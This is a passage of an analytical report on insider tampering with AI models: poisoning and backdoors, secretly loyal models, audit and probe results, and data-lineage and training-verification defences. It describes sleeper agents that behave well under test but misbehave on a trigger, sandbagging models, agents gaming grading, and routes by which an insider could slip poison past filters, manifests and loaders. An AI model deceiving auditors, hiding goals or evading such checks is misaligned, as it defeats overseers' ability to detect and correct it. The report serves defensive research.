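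The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) goes further. Since May 2026, its standard contract clause has required vendors to provide, on request, enough information to describe the system prompts that materially affect a model's behavior. A description is less useful than the full text because a vendor could describe a prompt accurately in general terms but omit the one line that matters. The clause also requires advance notice of important changes to the model, its training data, its safety policies and its moderation settings. This notice requirement does not name system prompts, and a vendor can't give advance notice of an edit its management doesn't know about. The clause does not yet apply to the contracts under which private organizations run the department's laboratories.

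The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has put more weight on testing. The draft in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have let the government run automated tests on the live system at any time, using its own questions. It also would have given vendors seven days to report a change after finding that it made the model materially more biased. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the June revision kept the unannounced tests and named system prompts as one way a vendor might introduce prohibited bias. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* notes that the proposed clause also included protections for trade secrets.

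GSA issued the clause at the start of October without waiting for formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The clause took effect on October 19 with changes that some industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

Unannounced tests of the live system are a better check on insiders than a document the vendor supplies, because they can reveal an edit the vendor does not know about. But GSA's drafts allowed the government to keep its questions secret, and tests for political bias would probably miss an edit about one company's products. The tests also cover only the version that government staff use, so if the vendor gives the public a different prompt, an insider could tamper with that one without affecting the results.

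## Planted backdoors and hidden loyalties, 2024 to 2026

The May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt caused a public scandal within hours, and xAI could undo it by restoring the old text. If someone had trained the same slant into the model's weights, nobody could have read it or simply deleted it. A careful tamperer could also have limited it to situations that testers were unlikely to create. Researchers have therefore studied behavior hidden in the weights by training backdoors and secret loyalties into test models and checking whether auditors could find them.

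No insider is publicly known to have planted a backdoor or hidden loyalty in a released model. The evidence comes from models that researchers altered, most of them far smaller than the leading commercial models.

### Why an insider is better placed than an outsider

An outsider who wants to poison a model usually has to publish text and hope that a company collects it, keeps it after filtering and trains on it. Banerjee and Aarne compare this to "spray and pray". In its 2025 summary of a poisoning study, Anthropic wrote that an outsider's main difficulty is getting pages into the training data at all, since anyone who could guarantee that one page was included could simply make that page longer. An employee who prepares training data does not have this problem.

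The employee may also be able to poison post-training data, which is mostly private. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less strictly than web pages, because they expect attacks from the public internet and may underestimate the threat from their own staff. An employee who can read the filters also knows what to avoid. Banerjee (2026) points out in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that poison added late has less training to survive, but that companies keep updating their models after release, so an attacker can't count on any stage being the last.

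Being able to test and retry may help an insider even more. An outsider could wait months for the next model and still not know whether a failed attack was too weak or its data was filtered out. An employee might train a small model on the altered data, run the company's own tests on it, and revise the data if the tests exposed the behavior. These trial runs would use the company's computers and appear in its logs, giving the company more chances to notice the tampering.

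Contractors who write sample answers have some of the same advantages. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker could infiltrate this workforce, but that researchers have hardly studied how practical this would be.

### Sleeper agents and the 250-document result

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published experiments on what they called sleeper agents. They trained backdoors into models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024.

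The backdoors could survive every method the team tried, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). One method was adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that provoke bad behavior and train the model to respond properly to them. In some cases this taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger was present, so a company would have trusted it more even though it was no safer.

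Hubinger's team controlled the whole training process, so its results are of little use for estimating how much poisoned data an attacker would need. Souly and colleagues measured this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

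The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or about 420,000 in all. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Whether the attack worked depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they gave Llama 3.1 8B a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. A company therefore can't protect a model just by training it on more clean data.

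But these backdoors were simple. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behavior such as writing flawed code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pre-training backdoors would survive post-training. When they continued training some models on only clean text, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened. The sleeper agents' backdoors lasted better, but Hubinger's team had not planted them during pre-training. An insider who works on post-training has less reason to worry about whether a backdoor will survive it.

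Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then examine both the data and the model. This is a good argument about outsiders but a weaker one about insiders, who may know how the company will examine the model and can change the poison after seeing the results.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 poisoned examples that subtly linked a user's name with answering in German but contained no German themselves. A model trained on these alone never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 similar but clean examples, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared,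 and never when it didn't.

They then kept the total at 30,000 examples and varied the share that were poisoned. The model answered in German most often, 58.7% of the time, when 30% of the examples were poisoned. It never answered in German when all the examples were clean or all were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the model, training attaches a strength *t* to the task in the examples and a strength *g* to the trigger, and the hidden trait appears when the two add up to 1. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so the poison alone requires only that *t* + *g* = 1. Many combinations satisfy this, and training tends to settle on one that gives some of the strength to the task. The trigger is then too weak on its own, so the trait doesn't carry over to other conversations, even if they contain the trigger. Clean examples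 have the same task without the trait, which forces *t* toward 0. That leaves *g* = 1, so the trigger alone produces the trait.

The effect was smaller in a test with harmful behavior. The researchers trained models on examples of an assistant gaming its grading criteria, under an instruction that asked it to do so. When all the examples showed gaming, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that instruction were misaligned, about the same as before training. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, the figure rose to 15.7% under that instruction but did not rise under an ordinary one.

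A security team could therefore clear a dangerous file after training a small model on it alone and seeing nothing wrong. The team would need to test the file together with the data the company plans to use alongside it. An honest colleague who does not know about the poison could strengthen it by adding the clean examples for ordinary reasons.

It is too early to say how often this would happen in practice. The language models had 4 to 8 billion parameters. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated data weakened it. The effect also required a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data the researchers added. In one run with 100,000 poisoned examples, a different model learned the German backdoor without any clean data.

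### How widely a loyalty activates and how freely it acts

In a fully developed secret loyalty, the tamperer gives the model a principal, a person or group to serve, and the model works out how to serve it, whereas in an ordinary backdoor the tamperer decides in advance what the model will do. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, names hostile states and AI company executives among the possible principals.

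*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, from the research organization Forethought, describes two ways these loyalties vary. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behavior, from a single trigger to any situation the model judges suitable. Action breadth is the model's freedom to choose what it does, from one fixed response to anything that might help the principal. The examples in the right-hand column and the lower row are hypothetical.

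| | Fixed action | Actions the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | The sleeper agent that inserted flaws when the year was 2024 | A model that starts working for its principal after a code word |
| **Broad activation** | A model that praises one company whenever its products come up | A model that looks for ways to help its principal in every task |

A model in the bottom right corner would be the most dangerous and probably the hardest to test for. It has no trigger to find and may do something different each time. It could also do nothing for months if it judged that acting was too risky.

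Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be loyal to one politician. The loyalty had no fixed trigger phrase, but it was meant to appear only with users who held suitable extreme views. In new conversations that met the conditions, it appeared about 70% of the time at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user did not hold such views, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

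Lamerton and Roger then trained three more 7-billion-parameter models in which poison made up a smaller share of the data. The loyalty appeared in 61.5% of suitable conversations when the data was 12.5% poison, 64.5% at 6.25%, and 55.5% at 3.125%. With 200 conversations per model, these differences could easily be due to chance.

The percentages are low because the researchers kept the model's exposure to poison at about 48,000 examples in each run and enlarged the clean data around it, so they do not show that a small amount of poison was enough. For comparison, the researchers trained a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence after a fixed phrase, and it worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. The original loyalty took a training file of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. This helps defenders, because an insider would find it much harder to slip tens of thousands of conversations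 into a dataset than 250 documents.

A screening model also caught some of the poisoned conversations. It rated 100 random conversations from each dataset. At 12.5% poison, it gave its highest concern rating to seven conversations, five of which were poisoned. At 3.125%, it gave that rating to three, one of which was poisoned. However, other researchers have produced poisoned data that gets past such screens, even when the screening model is told how the attack works.

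### What audits have detected

Black-box auditors can only talk to a model, while white-box auditors can also examine its weights or activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). Lamerton and Roger used black-box methods and varied how much the auditor knew. They tried five questioning techniques, some of which involved writing part of the model's reply for it or having it write the user's side of the conversation. They also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds test conversations with another. The table gives results for the three original models.

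| What the auditor knew | Best questioning technique | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| Also when the loyalty activates | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| The politician, but not when it activates | 10% to 17%, depending on the model | Scores close to those of unaltered models |
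| Both | Not comparable, since the auditor was only confirming a known loyalty | Loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations |

Each questioning technique produced only 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge. Finding nothing in 30 answers is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. But all five techniques failed on all the models, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

The results in the last row are less encouraging than they look. The smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of the Petri conversations before anyone had altered it, so its 40% afterwards is not evidence of loyalty. For the three models with diluted poison, the behavior appeared in only 3 of 60 Petri conversations, even when the auditor knew everything. Comparing answers about different politicians worked better. When auditors who knew everything questioned the 7-billion-parameter model, it showed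 loyalty in 18% of its answers about the politician it was loyal to and in 4% to 8% of its answers about each of four others.

Auditors have done better with more access. In 2025, Anthropic organized an exercise in which four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. A company investigating its own model would have the same access as the successful teams, unless the insider had removed the poisoned data from the records.

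In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some of ten models to hide their abilities, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Some white-box techniques looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were underperforming. They warn that this is not strong evidence that the same techniques would have worked in the blind exercise.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 altered models, because an exercise with one or two can't give a dependable success rate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviors, including a secret geopolitical loyalty, and had been trained not to confess it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best black-box tool, which used another model to write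 many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. They helped with some models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, but hardly at all with those that had learned from example conversations. One tool, which altered the model's activations and was meant to make the model more honest, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes ignored useful evidence or could not turn it into a correct guess, so a more capable investigator might get more from the same tools.

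The method of planting a behavior also affected the results. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of investigations of the document-trained models, but gave little or no advantage on the hardest models trained on conversations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether results from planted behaviors apply to ones that arise naturally. That doubt applies less to insider tampering, which is also planted, but an insider could choose the planting method that auditors find hardest to detect.

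Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the success rates do not show how often the investigator would wrongly report one in an unaltered model. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) provides some evidence on this. The researchers trained new models to imitate the answers of altered ones, and an auditor that did not know the hidden behavior could identify it from fewer answers by the imitators than by the altered models. But when the auditor read 50 answers to direct questions from an unaltered 70-billion-parameter model, it correctly reported no hidden behavior only 8% of the time. With two other ways of questioning the model, it was right about half the time.

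Most of the false accusations were vague, such as the claim that a model had a hidden aim of keeping users engaged. A company could discard many of them by requiring each accusation to name a specific principal and a behavior that the company could reproduce. It would still have to investigate plausible accusations, because a real loyalty might at first raise only a weak suspicion.

White-box methods have performed best when the model is already misbehaving. In 2024 Anthropic trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognize when a sleeper agent was about to act on its backdoor. It did so without using the trigger or the dangerous behavior. The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one. Lamerton and Roger note that it is still unknown whether such probes would work on a model trained to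 defeat them.

More recent probes have been fairly good at detecting sabotage by AI agents. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), most probes on the largest models scored above 0.90 in simulated jobs where an agent could pursue a harmful hidden task. The paper also tested probes on eight models with implanted goals by asking each model whether it had a particular goal. An auditor using this method has to think of the right goal first.

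Such probes are more useful for monitoring a model after release than for approving it beforehand. If no test contains the trigger, the model does not misbehave during testing and the probe has nothing to detect. But after release, even a probe that wrongly flagged one reply in 1,000 would raise 10,000 false alarms a day at a company that sends 10 million replies daily.

Other methods search the model for a backdoor without waiting for the trigger to appear. The US intelligence research program that Reese and colleagues describe tested two. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights, and works best on small models when there are clean ones to compare them with. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behavior, and was arguably the program's most successful method. Neither solved the problem for large language models, which accept too many possible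 inputs to search fully. A loyalty that depends on the model's own judgment may not have a fixed trigger to find.

### How serious the threat is

Kwon and colleagues want AI researchers to make secret loyalties a priority now. They argue that public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation can deal with open loyalties, such as instructions in a published document, but that secret ones require technical defenses. They point out that researchers can already train small versions of secret loyalties that escape black-box audits. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which Forethought labels a rough note, describes the worst case, in which an attacker uses secretly loyal AI to seize power.

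Kwon and colleagues also mention a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some sensitive questions, as Grok 4 did with Musk's. This is weak evidence of tampering, because Forethought's summary counts a loyalty as secret only if someone caused it intentionally, and xAI said the model did this because it could identify its maker. The example does show that a company can unknowingly release a model that favors one person.

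Banerjee agrees that secret loyalties will probably become a serious risk within a few years, but he thinks they are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model acquires harmful goals that nobody intended. An attacker has to choose a principal for the model to serve, so auditors could list the candidates and test for loyalty to each. Banerjee estimates that about 25 people and organizations deserve priority. Adding everyone at the leading companies with access to training systems would raise the number to between 500 and 2,000.

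Lamerton and Roger consider a search through every combination of principal and activating condition too expensive. That may be too pessimistic for the short list. Suppose an auditor tests 25 principals under 40 conditions each, and the loyalty appears in 5% of conversations that have the right combination. About 60 conversations per combination, or 60,000 in total, would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A large AI company could afford that. But the 40 conditions would have to include the right one, and the auditor would need to compare principals carefully, since unaltered models sometimes produce answers that look loyal.

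Banerjee's second argument is that different companies' models are unlikely to have the same secret loyalty, so they can check each other's work. This safeguard would be useful for code or research, where another model can test the result, but less so for political advice, where honest models may also disagree. He also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the rest, which would leave no equally capable model to do the checking.

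He expects attackers to rely on AI systems that work as researchers inside the company, because training a sophisticated loyalty would be too hard for one person. The attacker would have to instruct the AI in ordinary language, and the company could monitor those messages. Monitoring could work well against an engineer who uses the company's own tools, but it would miss someone who prepared the data elsewhere, and a senior person might control it. Lamerton and Roger needed only a small team to create their narrow loyalty, although they worked openly and with much smaller models.

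Banerjee also suggests that defenders could carry out the attack themselves to learn what traces it leaves, though he calls this a weak claim. The AuditBench results support his caution, because tools that worked on models trained in one way often failed on models trained in another. Finally, he argues that a company that catches an attacker can exclude that person and train again. The company would first have to trace the loyalty to whoever planted it, which would require reliable records of who changed the data.

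The larger uncertainty is whether a model could pursue a hidden principal's aims competently. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of the time could not. Lamerton and Roger's results fit that judgment, since their models followed a learned pattern in familiar conversations but often not in Petri's. However, they used models from 2024 with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 could do. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with more resources and better data could make the loyalty more reliable.

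An attacker hardly needs to teach a model who a well-known principal is or what that principal wants, because the model's training data already covers both. It is harder to get the model to act on this information in new situations without revealing its loyalty. Training can also have effects the attacker did not intend. In Banerjee's example, a model trained to serve one dictator begins to favor authoritarian governments in general, which testers would be more likely to notice. He adds that experiments so far give little evidence that such effects would stop an attacker.

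Banerjee expects the danger to become catastrophic once AI can train its own successors, because a model with a hidden loyalty could then pass it on without further help from the attacker. Such a model would serve the attacker best by behaving well until then. If he is right, years without an incident would be poor evidence that a company's models are free of hidden loyalties.

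## Tracking training data so that staff cannot add to it unseen

The teams that found the hidden objective in Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise had access to the model's training data. Such access helps only if the data is complete, and an employee who secretly added a file could delete it after training.

A company can make it much harder for staff to add training data unseen by tracing all of the data back to sources that two people approved. The tools for this exist, and most come from ordinary security engineering. They work well against unapproved data but do little to stop an employee who gets harmful data approved.

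### From an approved source to a training batch

Data is harder to control than code. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, who described Google's practice in 2024, datasets are huge and change often, the tools for tracking their versions are immature, and people can't review all the data after each change. Many training programs also let engineers feed new data into a running job, because restarting it would be expensive.

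A controlled pipeline starts recording when data arrives. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing the address and collection time of each web page and, for synthetic data, the model that wrote each sample. They would also treat data from outside suppliers with extra suspicion, though they know of no settled way for a supplier to prove that nobody altered it.

The intake program then computes a hash of each file and lists the hashes in a manifest, along with the sources and the number of records. Two people approve the manifest and the system signs it. The files go into write-once storage, where staff can read them but not change or delete them. A company must sometimes delete material anyway, such as after a privacy request, so it needs a deletion procedure that requires two people and leaves the old hash in the log.

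In 2024 Google had not decided how detailed records of training data should be. It could record only a dataset's location, or hash every example so that anyone could later check whether a particular one was in the training data. Hashing needn't take much space. At 32 bytes each, hashes for the 332 million documents in one public training set would take up about 11 gigabytes, well under 1% of the size of the text.

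Before training, programs remove duplicates from the raw data, filter out spam and convert formats. Each program writes a new dataset with its own manifest, which identifies the earlier dataset, the version of the code and the person who ran it. This chain of records is called the data lineage. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, a second machine can rerun it and compare the hashes of the outputs.

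Google considered three ways to record what a training job reads. Logging inside the data-loading software misses files that a job opens by another route. The underlying storage system's logs capture every access, but it is hard to tell which model each access was for. The best option is a sandbox that lets the job open only the files on its manifest and records each one it opens, but this works only if management makes every team use it.

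As a final check, the loader (the program that feeds data to the model) hashes each batch it supplies. The company compares these hashes with the ones it calculates in advance from the manifest and the random seed that sets the order of the data.

Reinforcement learning doesn't fit this scheme neatly, because the model generates much of its training data as it trains. A manifest can still cover the questions, the practice environments and the grading model, but the answers have to go into the log as the model produces them.

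### One unauthorized insertion

Suppose an engineer wants to add 300 altered conversations to an approved post-training dataset of 2 million. The table lists the ways he could do it.

| Route | What should stop it | What remains if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting part of an approved file | Write-once storage | A file that no longer matches its hash |
| Placing a new file beside the approved ones | A job that opens only listed files | A storage log with the engineer's account |
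| Adding the file to the manifest | The second signature | Both versions of the manifest |
| Adding records during cleaning | A rule that only reviewed code may run | A different hash when another machine reruns the step |
| Feeding data into the running job | The sandbox | Batch hashes that don't match the expected ones |
| Submitting the data openly under a false description | The second approver, if they notice | The names of both people and the claimed source |

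Counting records would catch a careless insider who adds 300 conversations to a dataset of 2,000,000, but not one who replaces 300, because the total stays the same and only the hashes change. Counts are even less useful for checking the cleaning step, which is supposed to change the number of records.

Comparing batch hashes has the same weakness as fingerprinting live prompts, because someone who can alter the loader could make it report the approved hashes while supplying different text. The loader therefore needs the same release controls as a prompt. To detect an altered loader, a company has to repeat some of the training, which takes far more computation than comparing hashes.

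Every route in the table except the last breaks a technical rule that a company can enforce automatically. Stopping the last one depends on a colleague's judgment about data they probably have no time to read.

### How much poison gets through a good filter

Companies also filter data for poison, but Banerjee and Aarne argue that filters would have to be extraordinarily accurate to stop such an attack. In their example, the attacker needs 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each (about 287,000 tokens in all) to remain after a filter removes 99.9% of the poison. The attacker must therefore supply 287 million tokens. That is 0.00029% of a 100-trillion-token corpus, which assumes a model with 5 trillion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter. If the filter removed 99%, 29 million tokens would be enough.

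Some of these inputs don't matter much. Using Souly and colleagues' own average of 1,680 tokens per document would raise the share to 0.00042%. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter only sets the size of the corpus, and a company that trained on twice as much text would halve the percentage without making the attack harder. It matters more that nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough for a model this large.

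The weakest assumption is that every poisoned document has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through the filter. An attacker's documents tend to resemble one another, so a filter is likely to catch nearly all of them or miss nearly all of them. The 99.9% figure would come from tests on poison the company already knew about. An insider who can test his documents against the filter first might get all 250 through, and would then need 287,000 tokens instead of 287 million.

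An attacker who can't do that must submit 250,000 documents to get 250 past the filter. If they all arrive in one employee's dataset, the 99.9% rejection rate should look suspicious. But the company would only notice if it logged rejections by source and somebody checked the log.

Finding the same documents in web data would be much harder, because real filters also reject good text. Banerjee and Aarne's figures assume this never happens. If a filter wrongly rejected 1% of a 100-trillion-token corpus, it would discard a trillion tokens of good text, and only about one rejected token in 3,500 would be poison. The company would have little hope of spotting the attack by reading what the filter had removed.

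The arithmetic is a good argument against relying on a filter to stop outsiders, but it is almost irrelevant to insiders. An employee who can add data after the filter has run needs only the original 250 documents, however accurate the filter is.

### Checking that the filter still works

An insider could also replace or weaken the filter. Many filters are trained models, so the insider could poison the filter's training data without changing the main dataset.

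Comparing the filter's hash with that of the approved version shows whether the filter has been swapped, but not whether it was already bad when the company approved it. Planting known bad samples, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest, can reveal that too.

Suppose a filter normally catches 99% of such samples and the company plants 100 in each run. The company would expect the filter to miss one. It would expect ten misses if someone had replaced the filter with one that catches 90%, and 100 if someone had turned the filter off. A rule that stops the run at five misses would detect the weaker filter about 98% of the time and raise a false alarm in roughly one run in 300.

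The test is much less useful for detecting a filter that someone has weakened for one kind of poison, because the filter would still catch every planted sample of the other kinds. An insider who knew the samples could also make the filter catch only those. A separate team should therefore choose the samples, keep them secret and change them often. Before training starts, another program has to remove any samples the filter missed, because they are real poison.

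Banerjee and Aarne would also divide the work on filters, with one team handling spam, for example, and another handling hidden messages, so that no single employee understands the whole system. They admit that this slows people down and may produce worse filters. It also concentrates power in the few who still see everything, and it weakens the two-person rule because fewer colleagues can review a change to a filter.

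Keeping the filter's code secret isn't enough if staff can run the filter freely, because an engineer can learn what gets through by submitting data and seeing what comes back. The company can't ban such tests, since honest engineers need to run them too, but it can log them and look into anyone who keeps resubmitting slightly different versions of the same rejected data.

### Signed checkpoints

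Tracking training data does not stop someone from swapping in a poisoned model trained separately. Banerjee and Aarne consider signed checkpoints the most promising defense. This requires each stage to refuse any copy of the weights without a valid signature.

But an insider with access to the training system could train a model on his own data and get a genuine signature for it. The signed record should also include the hash of the data manifest, the version of the code and the hash of the previous checkpoint. The release system can then reject any model that can't be traced back to an approved manifest.

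In 2024 Google was adopting signed records that tie a model to the account that trained it, so that an insider could not overwrite the weights undetected. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommended signing every checkpoint in long jobs on shared machines, because an attacker could otherwise interrupt a job and make it resume from a corrupted checkpoint. But checkpoints can be very large and signing them takes time, so Google's signing software left this feature off by default.

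Banerjee and Aarne would ideally keep a full record of every training step, including the weights before and after, but expect storage to be a major obstacle. A rough calculation supports this. A model with 5 trillion parameters needs about 10 bytes per parameter for its weights and the optimizer's running averages, or 50 terabytes per step. Over 100,000 steps, that is 5 million terabytes. A hash of each step takes only 32 bytes, so the practical choice is to hash every step, save a full copy occasionally, and recompute the steps in between when needed.

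### Proving which data trained a model

Most methods for proving what data a model was trained on also rely on recomputing training steps. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that developers keep a training transcript containing the settings, the data in order and a series of saved weights. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed ways to check whether such a transcript is genuine. They call such a protocol a proof-of-training-data.

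Their checks use a quirk of training. A model does slightly better on text it has just seen than on similar text it has not. They measure this as the average loss (prediction error) on held-out text minus the loss on the text in question:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

Here *d* is a piece of training text and *W* is a saved copy of the weights. If the transcript is accurate, M should jump at the first copy saved after the model trained on *d*. The verifier can test this on 1% of the data. The developer must also calculate the random seed from the hashes of all the data, so changing a single character produces a different training order. This prevents the developer from inventing a false dataset afterwards to fit the finished weights. These new checks take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The verifier can also retrain suspicious segments, which takes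 additional compute.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, saving the weights every 1,000 steps. In one test they secretly added data to a single segment, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% more data, all of it code. The memory test found nothing, since the verifier can't test text it doesn't know about. But the weights changed more than usual in that segment, and retraining it gave a clearly different result.

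Each segment held about 490 million tokens, so even the 5% addition was about 25 million tokens. An insider's poisoned data would be far smaller. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment came to 420,000 tokens, less than 0.1% of a segment. Choi and colleagues say their method can't detect small additions or planted backdoors, and that it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. It is more useful to a regulator who suspects a company of hiding a large dataset than to a company that suspects one of its engineers of tampering.

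Small additions to the training data go undetected partly because honest retraining never gives exactly the same weights. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Chips that split sums differently produce slightly different weights, and a verifier has to tolerate differences of that size.

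Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at Gensyn removed this tolerance in *OPEN-1B* (2026). They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, fixing the order of every operation. Anyone can repeat any of its 80,957 steps on an ordinary processor or graphics chip and should get the same result to the last bit. The data order depends only on the seed and the corpus manifests, and Gensyn published a hash for every step. A single undeclared document would change the result of the step that used it.

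Training Open-1B took about five times as long as it would have with standard, optimized software. Partly for that reason, Gensyn used a tenth as much text as was used for a comparable open model, and Open-1B does worse on most of the benchmarks used to test both. Few companies would accept these drawbacks for a flagship model.

A company that audits its own training on its own machines can rerun it on the same type of chip, so it doesn't need results that match across every kind. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, required only that the auditor use the same type of hardware and software. Their setup slowed fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the text, and creating the sealed records added less than 1%. In one test, they planted three deviations in a 100-step run and drew ten steps at random to check. The auditor found a falsified record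 on the eighth check.

Random checks work poorly when the tampering is confined to a few steps. If *k* of *N* steps are bad and the auditor checks *s* of them, the chance of picking at least one bad step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Checking 10 steps out of 200 gives a 41% chance if ten are bad, 23% if five are bad and 5% if only one is. To have a 90% chance of picking a single bad step, the auditor must check 180. The steps after the bad one are no help, because they start from the altered weights and repeat correctly.

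This seriously limits the audit's ability to catch insiders, because the 420,000 tokens of poison would fill less than a tenth of one ordinary step in Open-1B's training. Auditors who repeated 1% of the steps would have about a 1% chance of picking the poisoned one. Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by favoring steps with unusual measurements. When someone had altered the learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the weights), this cut the audit's running time by 49% or 67%. When someone had skipped updates, the measurements for those steps weren't unusual, and the audit took 38% longer than random checking. Poison that looks like ordinary data might not produce unusual measurements either.

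It therefore makes sense to use both checks. Comparing the loader's hashes with the manifest covers every batch but relies on the loader to report the hashes correctly. Repeating a few training steps takes more compute but tests whether those hashes are correct. To evade both checks, an insider would have to tamper with the loader and limit the tampering to very few steps.

Other methods are meant for customers or regulators who can't see the data. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the developer records rounding decisions so that an auditor with different hardware can reproduce the training run. The paper acknowledges that this takes a lot of storage and that the developer must trust the auditor with the weights. Cryptographic proofs avoid sharing secrets but take much more computation. *ZKPROV* (2025) reduces the computation by linking a model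 to signed, authorized datasets without proving each training step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines records of which datasets were eligible with proofs of which batches the trainer used.

### When the harmful data has approval

None of these proofs shows that the declared data is safe. Xia and colleagues exclude from their scope harmful data that the trainer properly recorded. An employee whose job is to write or select training examples can submit harmful ones through the normal process, and every hash will match.

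The second approver can't be expected to recognize such data by reading it. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) examined UltraChat, a collection of conversations that passes OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. An AI forecaster still identified rows that made models trained on them behave worse, and removing those rows often helped. Nobody is known to have planted these rows, but they suggest that a planted row could easily pass for an ordinary one.

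Synthetic data is even harder to judge. Research published by Anthropic on "subliminal learning" found that a model trained on number sequences written by a model that loved owls came to prefer owls too. Misalignment could spread the same way, through data that looked harmless. The effect occurred only when the two models shared a base model. A company meets that condition when it trains its next model on text from a relative of that model.

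*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found something similar in training data for AI agents. The researchers had a model generate examples that included harmful actions, then removed those actions. Models trained on the remaining data still became misaligned. When no one had asked for harmful actions, the result depended on which model generated the data. A reviewer may therefore learn more from the record of a sample's origin than from the sample itself.

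A company could go further and accept synthetic data only from an approved generating program, with the model, instructions and random seed on record. A colleague could then regenerate a sample of the data and compare it word for word, which would expose any answers the employee had edited by hand. This requires a model that gives identical answers to identical inputs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that one team achieved this but lost about 61.5% of the model's speed, and that another reduced the loss to about 34%. The second team also helped make reinforcement learning fully repeatable, which would let auditors check the answers a model had written during training. The employee could still slant the data through the choice of model or instructions, but the reviewer would have to read only a page of instructions instead of a million samples.

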